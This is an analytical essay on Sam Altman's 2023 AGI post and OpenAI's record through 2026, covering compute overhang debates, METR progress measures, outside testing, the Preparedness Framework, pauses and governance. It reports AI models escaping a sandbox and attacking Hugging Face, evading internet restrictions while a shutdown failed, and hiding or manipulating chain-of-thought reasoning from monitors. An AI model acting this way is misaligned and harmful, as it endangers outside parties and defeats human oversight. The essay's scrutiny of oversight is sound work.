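In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Garrison Lovely, a journalist, replied that the plan contradicted the footnote, since Altman had wanted AGI to come before the world had a lot of spare compute and was now trying to increase the supply. Lovely predicted that he would not raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI could not cite the danger of spare compute as a reason to hurry while trying to multiply investment in hardware.

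In this invented example, if AGI needs the amount of compute that companies would reach in eight years at threefold growth, they would reach it in 3.8 years at tenfold growth. Takeoff would then last 2 years instead of 4.2. More chips could therefore leave people less time both before AGI and during takeoff, even if companies used every chip as soon as it was made and no overhang formed.

One commenter, who worked on AI accelerator chips, thought Altman's plan could be defended on the grounds that the new chips would be used immediately. The commenter saw the danger as a large stock of idle, general-purpose chips that a new kind of AI could suddenly take over. The chips in Altman's plan would be specialized and already running known models, so developers would notice problems as they scaled up. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that chip factories would make whatever sold best,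 and that the extra supply would make other kinds of chips cheaper too. The commenter conceded that the plan would speed up takeoff, but still didn't expect it to be too fast for people to respond.

Byrnes had a longer exchange with Logan Zoellner, who thought Altman's plan made a slow takeoff more likely. Zoellner expected the first AGI to be less dangerous in a world already full of powerful AI, because other systems would already be using the opportunities it might otherwise exploit. He extended this to technology in general and suggested that pushing every branch of it forward would make people safer. Byrnes answered with two thought experiments:

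- If a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive the next day, and takeoff would be extremely fast.
- If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years and then carried on where they had left off, AGI would arrive twenty years later, and takeoff would be no faster or slower than before.

So whether bringing AGI forward slows takeoff, or delaying it speeds takeoff up, depends on what is holding progress back at the time. Byrnes thought most people who expected AGI to grow out of existing methods, apparently including Altman in 2023, believed that the limited number of chips was a large part of the constraint. Anyone who believes this should want to relieve the chip shortage last. Zoellner admitted that he might have got carried away with the idea of overhangs everywhere, but he still thought Altman's plan was largely aspirational and that any part of it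 that came about would have happened anyway.

Byrnes had the stronger argument. Zoellner's point about a world full of AI is a reason to release existing systems widely, but not to build more chip factories. Some other readers defended the plan by suggesting that Altman might believe faster progress is good for people alive today, and one thought OpenAI would be safer with a lead over its competitors in chips. Both may be sensible reasons for wanting more chips, but they replace the argument in the footnote rather than defend it. In a later comment, Lovely wrote that the criticism had aged well, because in 2025 OpenAI secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion.

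In January 2025 Altman said that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible than he had thought. This didn't contradict his post, in which he had called short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination without predicting it, and had expected the final stages to go quickly. But it weakened the case for hurrying, because he was now less confident that people would get the extra time a slow takeoff would give them.

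### Evidence on the pace of progress

By late 2026 the best public evidence on the pace of AI progress came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

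The rate of doubling seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it with the uncertainty in the human times included, and it moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase in task length was much easier for AI from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This finding makes models' recent progress look more impressive, because they have kept up the pace beyond 30 minutes.

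If the trend continued, models would go in a little under two years from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a full working year. That is very fast by a legislature's standards, but the growth would still pass through many intermediate steps, which is what Hadshar and Lintz meant by continuous. The data so far show no sign of the sudden jump that Soares expected, but they can't rule out a later one, because a trend among weaker systems may not hold once AI can do AI research without people.

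The time horizon also leaves out much of what research involves. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving at these tasks too. The newest reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. If models' judgement continues to lag behind their coding, research could still need people, which could slow takeoff regardless of the supply of compute.

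A fast takeoff would probably require AI to speed up its own development, and there is some evidence that this has begun. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported METR's estimate that progress on an Anthropic benchmark index had become 1.9 times faster since that month. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

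In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that OpenAI had got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three measures, but none on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. A single speed-up at each company looks more like the spread of a new training method than like AI improving itself at an increasing rate.

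In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who was calling for common limits on AI progress, published the company's pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, here OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. According to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the speedup could be anywhere from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

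This does not mean that OpenAI's models began improving seven times faster. Techkoll reported that two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching break. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later training made the models far more capable. He also passed on the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, though he doubted it himself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The loss can therefore fall quickly while overall progress stays on trend, or stay flat while models improve a great deal.

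The explanation most relevant to Altman's footnote came from another LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. gw suggested that it then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and took advantage of a compute overhang. gw did not claim to know that this had happened, but thought METR should have considered it. If the explanation is right, Altman was correct that spare compute can produce sudden progress, but a leading company's efforts to move quickly did not prevent an overhang from building up inside it.

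## What OpenAI did about its commitments, March 2023 to December 2026

Whether OpenAI kept its commitments is easier to check than Altman's theory of takeoff, which nobody can test before takeoff happens. But he worded most of the commitments so loosely that the company could technically keep them and still disappoint the people who had welcomed them.

### Outside testing

OpenAI released GPT-4 eighteen days after the post. Before the release, the Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. But OpenAI's report on GPT-4 said that the centre never had the version the company released and could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, so the testing fell some way short of an audit. The centre's testing team later became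 METR.

Outside testing has since become routine. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that the tests of GPT-5 covered areas including hacking, deception and laboratory work. Answering a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of o3, a reasoning model. But TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* that METR had less time to test o3 than it had for an earlier model. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

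Even an unhurried test before release would come too late for some dangers. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the escape and attack, and that outside evaluators needed to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to let such evaluators in, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would too.

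OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organizations. Six people from Apollo Research would spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce would spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

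The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors published them. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quoted, a finding cannot be redacted simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce disclosed a broader restriction in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It may not publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board will get Transluce's full findings, and Apollo and Transluce can both tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

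Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

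OpenAI has therefore done more than Altman promised in 2023 but less than he promised in September 2026. In the 2023 post, Altman wrote about audits before release, while the new assessors also examine training and internal use. But he never said what should happen after a bad result. Under its published terms, Transluce can take a concern to the board committee but can't stop a training run or a release.

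### Standards for stopping

The post called for public standards on when to stop a training run, and OpenAI published its own in December 2023. The first Preparedness Framework graded models from low to critical on four kinds of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

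The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A group of OpenAI's leaders assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's top management can reject. The board's safety committee oversees the decisions. The thresholds go some way towards the precise triggers Alexander had asked for, but OpenAI still sets them, measures its models against them and judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

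The revised framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. A sensible argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous ability protects people less once they can get it elsewhere. But if every company adopts such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. The 2025 clause covers the case where a careless rival gets ahead, whereas OpenAI's 2018 Charter said the company would stop competing if a careful rival got close to AGI.

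The framework had its first serious test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By October, the public was using a version with stronger safeguards.

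This is the best evidence that the commitment had some effect, because a published rule changed the development of a commercially important model. Yet the rule did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It announced that it would revise the framework again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

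Altman also wanted governments to have insight into large training runs. President Biden ordered companies in October 2023 to report runs above 10^26 computing operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union now requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with European and Californian rules on assessing catastrophic risks.

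### Slowing down

In May 2023 Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts, or that developers could agree to limit how much the capability of the best models grew each year, backed by a new international organization. They wanted this organization, which they compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit the most advanced efforts. The proposal went further than the February post, which had mentioned only a limit on the growth of compute, but it was not binding and did not specify a rate.

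OpenAI went on to arrange the enormous expansion in computing described earlier. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) still treated a slowdown of the whole field as something to consider later, as AI came closer to improving itself.

Ten months later, OpenAI's chief scientist thought that time had come. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that he expected progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the field had shared safety standards, and he wanted outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

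Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, and he did not propose that it leave the race. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI, though he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness. The defence argument is close to the Charter's reason for staying at the cutting edge.

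On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also published figures on how much AI agents were speeding up its research. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported that agents were doing 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every human workday. In mid-August, when OpenAI was telling the public that it had slowed down, experiments per researcher were at their highest level since records began in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

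The company had in fact stopped several kinds of work that summer, and it stopped more in September:

| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack | Running frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet | In stages, after checking each kind of work |
| August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
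| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It gave no date at the time |
| Late September | Training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools | It announced on 23 October that training had resumed |

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused great cost and delay, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many Astra and hacking-related research tasks were still paused in August because they had not yet met the tougher standard.

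The September pause also shows how badly OpenAI needed the extra time. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to stop any activity behind a top-priority alert if they could not tell within 30 minutes whether the alert was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

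Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training restarted after OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access. OpenAI therefore did slow down for weeks at a time, both before and after Pachocki's essay. A lasting effect is much harder to find. In November OpenAI had a newer version of Astra on the market and was preparing to show METR its largest reinforcement learning run yet, and METR's measurements showed AI as a whole still advancing very fast. The pauses also had a narrower purpose than the limit proposed in 2023. They were mostly meant to last until OpenAI could contain and monitor its models, and OpenAI set no limit on how capable the next ones could be.

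### Profit, control and the Charter

Altman had presented the nonprofit's power over the company as an existing safeguard. The board tried to use it on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed him for not being "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he agreed to return. Toner and McCauley, who had reviewed his post nine months earlier, left the board.

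Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. An outside law firm hired by OpenAI concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In either case, the board had the legal power to remove the chief executive but couldn't keep him out when the staff and the largest investor objected. Anyone who had counted on the nonprofit to stop a dangerous project against the company's wishes had good reason to doubt that it could.

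In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Investors received ordinary shares, with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors but owned about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. Altman had said in May 2025 that a cap made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not when there were many. The public lost its claim on profits above the cap, which the Foundation's share of future profits partly replaces.

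Control survived in a different form, through concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before letting the restructuring proceed. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 of them. The group thought the most important was a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. State officials can enforce these agreements, which they could not do with a blog post. But the directors must still be willing to act against the business, as the old board was, and able to withstand the reaction. OpenAI does not say in the notice it added to Altman's post which of the old safeguards have gone.

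OpenAI has given up its Charter promise to step aside, according to Euronews. Pachocki did not mention that promise in his essay. He wanted all the labs to slow down together, which would not require OpenAI to decide that a competitor deserved to win.

### Safety against capability

Altman wanted safety progress to speed up relative to capability progress. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's plan to build an AI that could do alignment research closely followed the post. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

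The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20%. OpenAI moved the remaining members to its other research groups, saying this would integrate safety work more deeply. When five senators asked about the pledge that summer, the company replied that it had always meant safety work across OpenAI rather than one team. That reading makes the promise very hard to check, because OpenAI decides which work counts as safety. The promise also covered only a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that compute became a small part of its total as the company expanded.

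By September 2026, Pachocki had written that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, thanks to methods OpenAI had worked on for a long time. But he warned that alignment might not improve fast enough to keep ahead of the models' growing intelligence.

He was more worried about monitoring. OpenAI relied chiefly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In training, OpenAI tried to reward only the results, not the reasoning, so that a model would have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. This monitoring was becoming less reliable because models now mixed their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI did have to supervise. Models were also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any of it out.

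There is no agreed way to measure safety against capability, but Pachocki's assessment is strong evidence that OpenAI has not met this aim, because he ran the research and had commercial reasons to give a more favorable account.

### Gradual deployment

OpenAI still releases its models in steps. In 2026 it went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra, and people could compare each with the last. But the released models give the public an increasingly poor idea of what OpenAI has. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mathematicians had to adjust to these results without being able to use or examine the model.

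OpenAI withheld more in December, when it and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). The companies told the American government first, did not name the algorithms and kept their methods secret to avoid helping attackers. This is consistent with Altman's post, in which he said OpenAI would change its deployment plans if releases empowered malicious actors, and few people would want OpenAI to publish such methods for the sake of gradualism.

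But this kind of secrecy weakens Altman's argument that society can learn from early systems in public use. The Hugging Face attack came from an unreleased model, and OpenAI learned from it only after the model had harmed someone outside the company. Holding back a release no longer keeps a model's mistakes inside the laboratory, and it gives the public less warning of them. The embedded assessors could provide some of that warning, but Transluce, for one, has had to agree not to publish what it finds about OpenAI's unreleased models.
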